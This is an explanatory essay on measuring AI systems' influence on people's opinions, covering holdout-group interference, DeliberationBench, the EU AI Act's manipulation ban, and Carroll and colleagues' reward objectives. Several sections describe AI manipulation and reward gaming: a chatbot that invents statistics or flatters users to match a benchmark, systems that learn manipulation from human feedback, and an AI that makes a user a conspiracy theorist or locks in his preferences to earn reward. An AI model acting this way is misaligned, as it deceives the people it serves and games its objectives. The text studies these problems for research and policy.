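A deactivation experiment or a chatbot trial takes a system away from a few people while everyone around them keeps using it. The result can differ, even in sign, from what would happen if everyone stopped. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked US college students to put a price on stopping alone and on everyone stopping together.

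### Leaving alone and leaving together

The students put a monetary value on going four weeks without TikTok or Instagram in three situations. In the first, only the student left the platform. In the second, the researchers had also offered the other participating students at the university money to leave. In the third, one student's decision applied to every participating student, and that student could either demand payment for a shutdown or give up money to cause one. The main samples had 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

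| Situation | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Require $55 | Require $47 |
| Leave when the others have been asked to leave | Require $39 | Require $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to pay for the joint shutdown. The median Instagram user would have wanted $10 to accept it, so the average for Instagram reflects strong feelings among a minority. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid $65 on average to have the others leave it.

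To explain the pattern, let u(x, X) be the platform's value to a student, where x is 1 if the student uses it and 0 if not, and X is the share of other students who use it. The price at which a student would leave while others stay is u(1, X) − u(0, X), while the value of the platform's existence is u(1, X) − u(0, 0). Because Bursztyn and colleagues set u(0, 0) to zero, the two differ by u(0, X), the value to a student of being without the platform when others use it. If we treat the participating students as the whole campus, the TikTok averages give rough values for these quantities.

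| | Others use TikTok | Others have left |
|---|---|---|
| Student uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| Student doesn't use TikTok | −$79 | $0 |

A student is better off with TikTok whatever the others do, by $55 or $39 depending on what they do. Yet when they all use it, each is $24 worse off than if none did. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. When they asked students why they used a platform they would rather did not exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out. They repeated the experiment with map apps, where non-users have less to miss, and users placed a positive value on the apps' existence, so a general dislike of technology companies doesn't explain the results for TikTok and Instagram.

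The joint shutdown never took place because the researchers did not get the required two thirds of students to take part at any university. In the Instagram study, students had put the chance of success at about 45%, so many of them answered as if the choice might be real. Still, they were predicting how they would feel in a situation none of them had experienced. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users had agreed to take part in a deactivation study.

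A simpler question also gave a different ranking of the platforms. Only 33% of the TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 57% of the Instagram users said they would prefer one without Instagram. This question was about the whole world rather than a month on one campus, but the reversal still suggests that the exact amounts are unreliable. The gap between how users value leaving alone and leaving together is more reliable, and it is large on both platforms.

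A company can also widen this gap on purpose. Suppose TikTok made life without an account $20 worse and changed nothing for its users. Students would then require $75 to leave on their own, so the app would look more valuable without making its users better off. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) recommends regulating design features that do this. If we judge a system by comparing its users with a lone leaver, it has an incentive to harm the lone leaver, just as a feed scored on an evening survey has an incentive to influence the answers.

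### A holdout group that has absorbed most of the influence

These prices measure what students want, not how a platform changes anyone's opinions. But experiments on opinions face the same difficulty, because people influence each other. Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. "Without the AI" can then mean that one person goes without it or that everybody does.

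In this illustration with invented numbers, a person's view on some numerical scale equals 0.75 times the average view in the population, plus 2 if they use the system. If nobody uses the system, the average is 0. If everyone starts using it, each view first rises by 2. This raises the average by 2, which raises each view by another 1.5, then by 1.125, and so on, for a total increase of 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8.

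| Share using the system | Average view | Users' view | Non-users' view | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Almost everybody | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

A tiny holdout group differs from users by 2 on average, but switching the system off for everyone would move the average by 8. So three quarters of the system's influence has reached the people in the holdout group, even though they have never used it.

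A larger trial of the same kind would not reveal this, because the difference would be 2 whatever weight people gave the average. The whole effect would be 2 if people ignored each other, but 20 if they gave the average a weight of 0.9. Spillovers can also make the whole effect smaller than the difference. If people reacted against the majority, with a weight of −0.5, switching the system off for everyone would move the average by only about 1.3.

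If a company uses the holdout group as a baseline, the error carries over into training. A penalty on each user's distance from the holdout group would count only 2 points of influence when the system had caused 8. If the company instead scored posts by the holdout group's preferences, it would be using preferences that the system had largely formed.

Counting each user's own change separately leaves the same gap. Giving the system to one more person raises that person's view by about 2. It also raises each other person's view by an amount too small to detect, but these amounts add up to 6 across the population.

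### How influence reaches people who don't use the system

Conversation is the most obvious way a system's influence reaches people who don't use it. Someone who has given up a feed still talks to colleagues who read it. Non-users also share newspapers, television and online forums with users. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites an analysis of Reddit's largest political forum, which found more ideological division after ChatGPT's release, but less toxicity and less hostility between the sides. If ChatGPT caused those changes, they also reached people who read the forum but never used a chatbot.

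A ranking algorithm can also affect a holdout group through the people who make the content. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) point out in *Performative Power* that video creators may adjust the length, type and description of their videos to suit a platform's ranking algorithm. If they do, even a holdout group with a chronological feed sees videos designed for the algorithm.

A control group can be influenced through the AI model it uses. Suppose a company withholds a chatbot's memory feature from 1% of users, and memory makes the other 99% more dependent on the chatbot. If the company trains its next model on everyone's conversations, the control group will receive a model that has learned mostly from the more dependent users. The company could prevent this by training a separate model for the control group, but it has no comparable way to prevent users from influencing each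 other when they talk.

### Experiments on whole communities

One remedy is to randomise communities, such as colleges or towns, so that most of a person's friends are in the same group. The campus shutdown shows how hard this is to arrange. Bursztyn and colleagues recruited through a company whose panel included an average of 7% of the undergraduates at the sampled colleges, far short of two thirds.

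Such trials also need many more people. Students at the same college resemble each other, so each extra student there adds less information. If 5% of the variation in opinions lies between colleges, a trial with 10,000 students, 100 at each of 100 colleges, is about as informative as one that assigns 1,700 students individually.

People in a community are also influenced by people outside it. The students estimated that fellow college students made up 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram. Suppose, generously, that all of those friends attend the same college and that 60% of the social influence in the illustrative model comes from campus. If one campus switches the system off while the rest of the country keeps it, the average there falls from 8 to about 4.4. The trial would measure an effect of 3.6, which is closer to the truth than 2 but still less than half the true effect.

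Researchers can measure spillovers more directly by varying the share of people they treat. They might give the system to 25% of people in some towns and 75% in others, then compare the people without it. In the model, if the towns are sealed off from each other, non-users would be at 1.5 in the first group of towns and 4.5 in the second. Extending the line through these points gives 0 when nobody has the system and 6 when nearly everyone does. Adding the direct effect of 2 to that 6 gives the full effect of 8. Researchers need enough towns at each level, and they must assume that the line is straight. If opinion shifts suddenly once 90% of a town uses the system, data from towns at 25% and 75% would not show it.

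A staggered launch takes less extra work, because companies often release products region by region anyway. Regions still waiting for the product serve as the comparison, as long as the company doesn't launch first where it expects the strongest response. But the comparison ends when the last region gets the product. If each round of social influence in the model takes a month, the difference between regions would be 2 after one month, 3.5 after two and 4.6 after three. If the last region got the product after two months, the measured difference would be less than half of the eventual effect.

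A national ban comes closest to switching a system off for everybody, and researchers don't have to recruit anyone. But a ban covers one country at one moment, often during the political dispute that led to it, so something else may explain any change in opinion. Some people will also evade the ban, and it takes the system away only after people have used it. On X, the accounts that people had followed while the algorithm was on kept shaping their feeds after they switched it off. A whole country's habits and institutions could preserve a system's earlier influence in the same way.

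### Performative power

Hardt and colleagues propose a measure of influence that is defined for a population from the start. A firm's *performative power* is how far it could change its participants by altering its algorithm:

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is the data describing participant u under the firm's current conduct, z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f, and dist is a chosen measure of distance. The maximum is over all actions under consideration. For viewers, z might be the hours they spend on radical videos, and for creators, the features of the videos they make. In the illustrative model, everyone uses the system, and switching it off for everyone moves each person by 8, so P is at least 8.

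The formula averages each person's distance, so opposite changes don't cancel. This also means experiments usually can't measure P exactly, but they can give a lower bound, because the average distance is never smaller than the change in the average.

Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study of search adverts. Moving an advert from second position to first added 0.0048 clicks per display, 21% more than the 0.0233 clicks for adverts in second position. They treat 0.0048 as a lower bound on the search engine's power over what people click.

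This step assumes no interference, so the measure covers a population but the method of estimating it does not fully do so. In the illustrative model, a small experiment gives a lower bound of 2 when the effect of a full shutdown is 8, so the bound is valid but low. When people react against the majority, the same experiment still gives 2, but the effect of a full shutdown is only 1.3, so 2 is no longer a valid lower bound for that action.

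A firm's performative power also limits how much it can gain by changing people. Hardt and colleagues distinguish *learning*, where the firm fits its predictions to people as they are, from *steering*, where it moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. They prove that when performative power is low, steering can improve a firm's predictions only slightly over learning, provided that small changes in the data don't cause large changes in the firm's losses. A regulator who found that a firm had low performative power would therefore have less reason to worry about what the firm's objective rewards.

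The baseline in the formula is the firm's current conduct, not a world without the firm, so a platform that had already made its users as partisan as they could become might have little power to change them further. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that the measure can also be applied to the effect of something a firm has already done, but that requires estimating what people would have been like otherwise. Hardt and colleagues add that power is not the same as harm, which needs a separate argument.

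Their model of competition has a similar limit. In one version, neither of two firms offering perfect substitutes has performative power, because participants can switch to the other. This result concerns what either firm can do alone. If two chatbots share the same slant, switching between them doesn't help a user escape it.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Experiments on AI and opinion mostly measure the direct effect, the 2 in the illustrative model. One example is a study by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from an AI that the researchers had instructed to favour one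 side. Those who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, and about three quarters of them called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggested text. A company that estimated influence by counting accepted suggestions would miss these people. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

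Naaman told Science News that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. The experiments show that a deliberately biased assistant can shift its users' views. They don't show that the assistants on people's phones have such a bias, that the shift lasts until election day, or that it would persist after users heard opposing arguments. They also leave out conversation between participants, which could spread the shift or weaken it. The same assistant's effect on a whole country could therefore be larger or smaller than half a point.

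The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world or more effective than manipulation by people. It gives reasons why manipulation might be weaker there than in the laboratory, including the cost of getting content in front of people and the presence of competing views. It also says that researchers lack methods for detecting how small losses of individual autonomy might add up across a society. Without such methods, a lack of evidence for large effects is only weak evidence against them.

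### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study how influence spreads through training data. They suggest that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and learn from those users again, until the population settles on beliefs that may be false and are hard to dislodge.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines everybody's beliefs. People treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own measurements, so they count those measurements twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their overconfident beliefs. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other's belief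 as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone converges on the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1,

and that above this threshold the group is certain not to.

With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights may shrink as the group grows, so this result doesn't show that lock-in is almost inevitable for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. If the AI simply averaged its users, giving each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition for lock-in would become λ₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Fact-checking and knowledge that the AI gains independently of its users would also work against lock-in, but the model includes neither.

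Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model to simulate 100 people holding opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that could see everyone's opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people were told how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence about the topics, so the result shows how this kind of loop can behave but is weak evidence of how strongly real people would respond.

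Their evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages, and checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer model version. It did at all three switches they could study. The baseline is the earlier trend, extended past the switch as if the old version had stayed.

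The overall trends were less consistent. Messages to GPT-4 became less varied over time, while messages to GPT-3.5-turbo became more varied. In an analysis that followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for user identity, all six measures of variety declined after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

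Even a firmly established drop would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis. The messages show what people asked a chatbot about, and someone can ask about fewer topics without changing their mind on any of them. A new version might also be better at certain tasks and so attract more requests of one kind. Every user on the site moved to the new version at once, so there was no control group for telling these explanations apart.

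Qiu and colleagues recommend randomised trials, run either by AI companies or by outside researchers with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. Assigning individual users to different replies would test whether a model influences them. To test the whole feedback loop, in which the model also learns from its users, a company would need several separate populations, each with its own model that learned only from that population. It could then see whether each group's views narrowed and whether different groups settled on different views. Few companies would want to train and run that many models for an experiment.

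### When nearly everyone has used AI

All of these designs need some people or places that the system has hardly reached, and these are becoming rare. Metaxa and Engler report that 13% of eligible UK voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election. In a March 2026 poll, 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. Bengio and colleagues put ChatGPT alone at 700 million weekly users, up from 200 million a year earlier.

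People who still avoid AI are a poor substitute for a randomised control group. They chose to avoid it, so they probably differ from users in other ways, and they live among users, who may influence them. Using surveys from before 2022 as the comparison applies the starting-state baseline to a whole society, but people's opinions would have changed since then even without chatbots.

Researchers also can't easily reconstruct what the systems told people. Metaxa and Engler point out that chatbot answers change often and mostly disappear, so if no one recorded a model's answer to a question last year, nobody can find out now what it would have been. Through their project AI Watchman, they ask AI models the same questions about hundreds of topics every week and store the answers. Such a record could help researchers date a change in a model and look for a change in public opinion soon afterwards.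 They would learn how one version of AI compares with the next, which is useful to a company or regulator choosing between them.

The comparison with no AI at all requires someone whom AI has not influenced, even indirectly. A child who has never used a chatbot may still have teachers who use one to plan lessons and parents who ask one for advice. In the illustrative model, that child is at 6, and researchers have nobody at 0 for comparison.

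## Deliberating citizens as the standard for AI influence

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares chatbots' influence on political opinions with how people's views change when they discuss an issue under fair conditions. Researchers can use this baseline even if they can't find people untouched by AI. The baseline is a person who has changed in a way that Hewitt and colleagues consider legitimate, so a chatbot that left everyone's opinions as they were would depart from it. Under a no-AI baseline, the same chatbot would often look ideal.

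### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polling* at Stanford University in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens about a set of policy proposals. They then give the participants balanced briefing materials, put them in small groups with people who may disagree with them, and let them question experts with competing views. Afterwards they repeat the survey. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

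The benchmark uses four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Of its 65 proposals, 29 concern US policy, such as a wealth tax or new nuclear plants. The other 36 concern chatbots, for example whether they should use people's past conversations without telling them.

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, give the principle behind the benchmark: an AI system's influence on a user should resemble the influence a deliberative poll on the same topic would have had. Philosophers have similarly proposed judging people's preferences by what they would want if they were better informed, but in deliberative polls researchers have observed real people becoming better informed.

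However, the polls show only how the average opinion of a different group changed, so the researchers have to assume that the average opinion of another random sample would have changed similarly. A before-and-after comparison can also include the effects of anything else that happened between the two surveys.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned 4,088 people in the US to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The travel group was needed because many of the proposals are about chatbots, and simply using one might change someone's opinion of them.

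Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. Discussions lasted ten minutes on average. In the discussion group, the researchers told the model only to keep its name and company secret. The experiment therefore measured how the models influence people by default, unlike the chatbot trial in which Google DeepMind gave its model a covert aim.

Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on US policy and 1.30 points on chatbot policy. These figures count movements in both directions, including the small inconsistencies that appear whenever people answer a question twice, so they overstate the models' influence. To compare the models with the polls, the researchers averaged the changes for each proposal, which mostly cancels out random inconsistencies.

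The average changes after AI conversations were positively associated with those in the polls (p = 0.02 for US policy and 0.01 for chatbot policy). The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none existed. The travel group showed no significant association on either set of questions (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the issue produced the association. This is the most likely explanation, but the travel group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and a weak association would have been harder to detect. A direct test of whether the two groups' associations differed would be stronger evidence. The 65 proposals also provide less evidence than 65 independent ones would, because some are closely related. Three propose ranked-choice voting, for local, state and congressional elections,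 and someone who changes their mind about one will probably change it about the others.

### What a positive correlation can hide

A correlation shows whether two sets of changes follow the same pattern across proposals, but not whether they are the same size or go in the same direction. In this example, with invented numbers, both chatbots correlate perfectly with the poll.

| Proposal | Change in the poll | Change after chatbot A | Change after chatbot B |
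|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax | −1 | −0.1 | +1 |
| Ranked-choice voting | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| New nuclear plants | +1 | +0.1 | +3 |

Chatbot A has a tenth of the poll's influence. Chatbot B makes people more favourable to everything, including the wealth tax that deliberating citizens turned against. To detect chatbot B's bias, a company would have to compare the changes directly as well as measure their correlation.

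Two influences can also change a group's average opinion by the same amount but have opposite effects on disagreement. Suppose half of a group rates a proposal 4 and the other half rates it 6. If deliberation moves the opponents to 5 and leaves the supporters at 6, the average rises from 5 to 5.5 and the gap between the halves narrows from 2 points to 1. If a chatbot moves the opponents to 3.5 and the supporters to 7.5, the average also rises to 5.5, but the gap widens to 4 points.

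The experiment found a much smaller difference of this kind. The standard deviation of people's ratings rose by 0.11 on US policy and 0.10 on chatbot policy after AI conversations, but fell by 0.13 in the original polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls, but barely changed after AI conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

The increase in spread did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so some of it may come from rating the same proposals twice. The evidence that AI conversations failed to bring people's views closer together is stronger than the evidence that they pushed those views further apart. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be responsible, since a chatbot may agree with a user more readily than a stranger with opposing views would, but they did not test this.

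The association with the polls also held within political parties and among people with similar initial opinions. This makes it less likely that the overall result comes from one group moving as deliberating citizens did while another moved the opposite way. But a positive correlation among Democrats, for example, still doesn't show that they moved as far as Democrats in the polls did.

The six models had similar effects. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets (p = 0.01), and there is about an 11% chance that at least one of 12 independent comparisons would give such a result by luck. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Participants found GPT-5 less compelling and enjoyable than most of the other models, yet it changed their opinions about as much. A company therefore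 can't rely on users' ratings of a chatbot to measure how much it influences them.

### A fair process and its results

Hewitt and colleagues argue that deliberative polls largely avoid three worries about AI influence: that it could favour one political side, move people away from the truth, or bypass their own judgement. Talking to people who disagree is not a left-wing or right-wing activity, participants tend to learn relevant facts, and they change their minds mainly because of reasons they accept. People who disagree about taxes could therefore still agree that deliberation is a fair way to change someone's opinion about taxes. This is an advantage of using deliberative polls over asking a company to decide which opinions its users should have.

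But the benchmark measures the results of the fair process and does not examine how the chatbot produced similar ones. A jury's verdict has authority because the jurors heard the evidence from both sides, and the same verdict from a bribed jury would lack that authority. Similarly, a chatbot could invent statistics or leave out one side of the argument and still move people in the same direction as deliberating citizens. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also testing whether a model makes people's beliefs more accurate and represents different viewpoints fairly.

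This gap is also a good reason to follow their advice not to train models on the benchmark. A chatbot rewarded for matching the polls would have an incentive to change users' opinions by any effective means, including flattery and false claims. It would earn the reward by changing the user's state, which is the causal path that a path-specific objective excludes. The researchers treat a correlation of zero or below as a warning that someone should investigate, but they do not regard a perfect correlation as the goal.

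A departure from the polls isn't always a fault either. A model might have better information than the briefing materials contained, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that it would be wrong to penalise it for persuading people with that information. They recommend examining each large difference and being especially suspicious of any that benefit the model's developer. The proposal to let chatbots use past conversations without telling users is an obvious one to check.

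The process has its own biases. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues note that no expert can do this from a completely neutral position. The idea that open debate is the right way to form opinions comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data come from the US.

Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, among other issues, because too much had changed since the most recent poll, and they expect many of their current questions to need new data soon. The 2019 and 2021 polls took place before ChatGPT existed. Citizens in a new poll will arrive with opinions that chatbots have helped to form, as people in control groups now do, and they may consult a chatbot between sessions. If every popular model had the same slant, some of it would enter the standard for judging the next model.

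Testing every new model on thousands of people would be expensive, so the researchers plan to use simulated users and run a human experiment only when the simulation gives an unusual result. That would work only if the simulation rarely missed a harmful model. Earlier studies found that chatbots behave differently with simulated users and that language models predict changes in people's beliefs only moderately well, so it might miss some.

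### The counterfactual in European law

The European Union's AI Act contains a different counterfactual test. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain AI systems that manipulate people into "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

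- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

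A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Penalties for breaking it have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans to Article 5 on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, but it left point (a) unchanged. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

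The word "otherwise" leaves the baseline open. In different passages of the guidelines, the Commission compares a person's decision with the one they would have made without the manipulative technique, without any exposure to the AI system or its deceptive content, or with full awareness of what was influencing them. Suppose a chatbot invents a deadline to sell someone an insurance policy for €900. An honest chatbot would have sold them a policy for €300, and without any chatbot they would have bought nothing. They therefore spent €600 more than they would have with an honest chatbot and €900 more than they would have with none. If they had known the deadline was false, they might have distrusted the seller and gone to a competitor.

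The honest chatbot would also have led the person to a decision they would not have made without it. It would still be legal, because the ban excludes *lawful persuasion*, which the Commission describes as transparent influence that gives people accurate information and leaves them free to decide. Applying the law therefore requires judging both the technique and the counterfactual, whereas DeliberationBench leaves the technique to other tests.

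### Proving manipulation and harm

The European Commission asks regulators for sufficient indication that the technique is likely or able to change people's behaviour, based on the circumstances, scientific knowledge and available information about the system's real-life effects. Regulators do not have to prove that it has already changed anyone's behaviour. This is much easier than establishing what a particular person would have done without it.

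The guidelines recommend considering an "average" individual in the group that the system affects. The Commission takes this idea from consumer law, where the average consumer is reasonably well informed and attentive, and where regulators don't have to show that a given percentage of people were misled. A randomised trial could provide useful evidence, but its average effect would not be conclusive. If a companion app made 2% of its users severely dependent and left the rest unaffected, the average effect would be small and the typical user would be fine. In such cases the Commission allows regulators to look at specific people, particularly when the manipulation is personalised or harms a vulnerable group.

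The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how long it lasts or whether it can be reversed. Psychological harm may build up gradually and is harder to measure. A regulator also considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable precautions. Harm does not count if it comes from outside causes the company could not foresee or control, such as a crisis in a user's personal life.

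The company doesn't need to have intended any of this. The Commission's example is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn better human feedback, the problem that path-specific objectives address. But if manipulative behaviour is merely incidental and the company has taken suitable precautions, the Commission does not regard the system as using purposefully manipulative techniques.

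The benchmark and the law can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same chatbot. Suppose deliberating citizens became more favourable to a wealth tax. A chatbot that made its users more favourable to one by inventing statistics would match the polls despite its deception. It would probably not break Article 5(1)(a) either, because a changed opinion about tax is unlikely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that turned people against the tax with accurate arguments would depart from the polls, but its persuasion would be lawful. The Commission's example of a likely violation is a well-being chatbot that pushes users into excessive exercise without rest or water until some suffer heart attacks, a subject no deliberative poll has covered.

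## Eight objectives for a user whose preferences the AI can change

Many of the difficulties so far arise because companies can't see what their users want, and nobody can observe the same person both with and without an AI. Carroll and colleagues (2024) set these difficulties aside by assuming that a designer knows every set of preferences a user could come to have, and how likely each of the AI's actions is to produce it. They then compare eight objectives the AI could maximise and find a flaw in each.

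### A decision process with several reward functions

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability of each situation following from each action, and one reward function that rates every step. A *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds a user state, θ, which the AI's actions can change. Each user state has its own reward function, R_θ, so one person may rate the same step differently at different times.

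These reward functions also cover actions the AI might take while the user is in a different state. For example, a sober person can object to a friend handing them their car keys later that night, even if they know they will ask for the keys when drunk.

The baseline is the *inaction policy*, under which the AI always does nothing. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the courses the user state could take under this policy. A policy influences the user if it changes any of these probabilities.

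This definition compares probabilities rather than individuals, so it misses the opposing changes in the opposite-readers model of the two-step feed. Its advantage is that a company able to measure user states could test for this kind of influence with an ordinary randomised trial.

Carroll and colleagues call a process *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the user could come to have. In that case, somebody has to decide whose ratings count.

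### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The inaction payoffs below come from an appendix example that they describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.

| Bob's preferences | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
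|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Changed | −100 | +100 |

The natural Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the changed Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stopped believing them. The process is therefore normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, with each step rated by the preferences he has at that step. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Constant exposure earns −100 for the first step and 100 for each later one, or 100H − 200 in total. Doing nothing earns more over one step (10 against −100) and two steps (20 against 0), but exposure earns more over three (100 against 30). An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the first exposure were rated −10,000 instead of −100, exposure would still earn more in any plan of 113 steps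 or more.

Anyone who says the AI has done Bob a favour because the changed Bob is happier is assuming that we can add the ratings of two different Bobs as if they used the same scale. Carroll and colleagues show the problem with another example. A user originally rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after being changed rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of the user agree that the AI should never influence them. But over three steps inaction earns 15, while influencing the user twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An AI that maximizes the total would therefore influence the user, because the changed user rates both actions higher.

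Letting each Bob adjust his ratings to protect his interests wouldn't help. The natural Bob could rate exposure low enough to outweigh any later gains, the changed Bob could then raise his ratings, and so on without end.

### The eight objectives compared

Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man called Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He won't pursue it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

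The table gives the best policy for each objective, according to Carroll and colleagues. When several policies tie, they list the one that seems least desirable.

| Objective | Whose preferences rate the steps | What the AI does with Bob | What it does with Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each step | Shows conspiracy theories | Nothing |
| Final reward | The user's at the end, for all steps | Shows conspiracy theories | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step |
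| Initial reward | The user's at the start, for all steps | Nothing | Makes him a poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the user would have had at each step without the AI | Nothing | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each step, with influence forbidden | Nothing | Nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | Nothing | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
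| Pareto rule | Every set the user could have, with none worse off than under inaction | Nothing | Nothing |

The final-reward rule produces an odd-looking policy for Derek. If the AI stops encouraging him just before the end, his old ambition returns in time for him to look back on his life as a poet with approval.

Carroll and colleagues match several of these objectives to current practice, but warn that each match depends on simplifying assumptions. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning roughly maximise real-time reward, because people click according to their current tastes. Chatbot training resembles final reward, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. It also resembles myopic reward if we treat each reply as a separate step. Looking only one step ahead protects Bob as long as he still has his natural preferences, but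 clickbait earns reward immediately, so a myopic system would still choose it.

Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right preferences, but it offers no help in picking them.

### Lock-in under initial preferences

The table assumes that Bob starts with his natural preferences. Suppose he already believes conspiracy theories when the company learns what he wants. Initial reward then gives +100 for every step on which the AI shows them and −100 for every other step, so the AI keeps showing them. If Bob lost interest, the AI would draw him back in against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

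The frozen preference model has the same weakness, which is more serious than being out of date. An AI that maximises initial reward over many steps may prevent a user from changing their mind if staying the same is better according to their old preferences. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient approves of at the first session could reinforce unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

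Relearning the user's preferences every month might not fix this. Once the AI has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist for a month, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

### Rating each step by the natural course

Natural-shifts reward avoids lock-in when the user would have changed anyway. The AI maximises the expected value of

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where s_t is the situation and a_t the AI's action at step t. Each step gets the average rating of all the people the user might have been by then without the AI, weighted by how likely each one was.

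Because the formula uses only the probabilities of these user states, it avoids the cross-world assumptions behind a path-specific objective. Its drawback, as with the recanting twin, is that it compares each user with a random draw from the baseline population rather than with their own counterfactual self.

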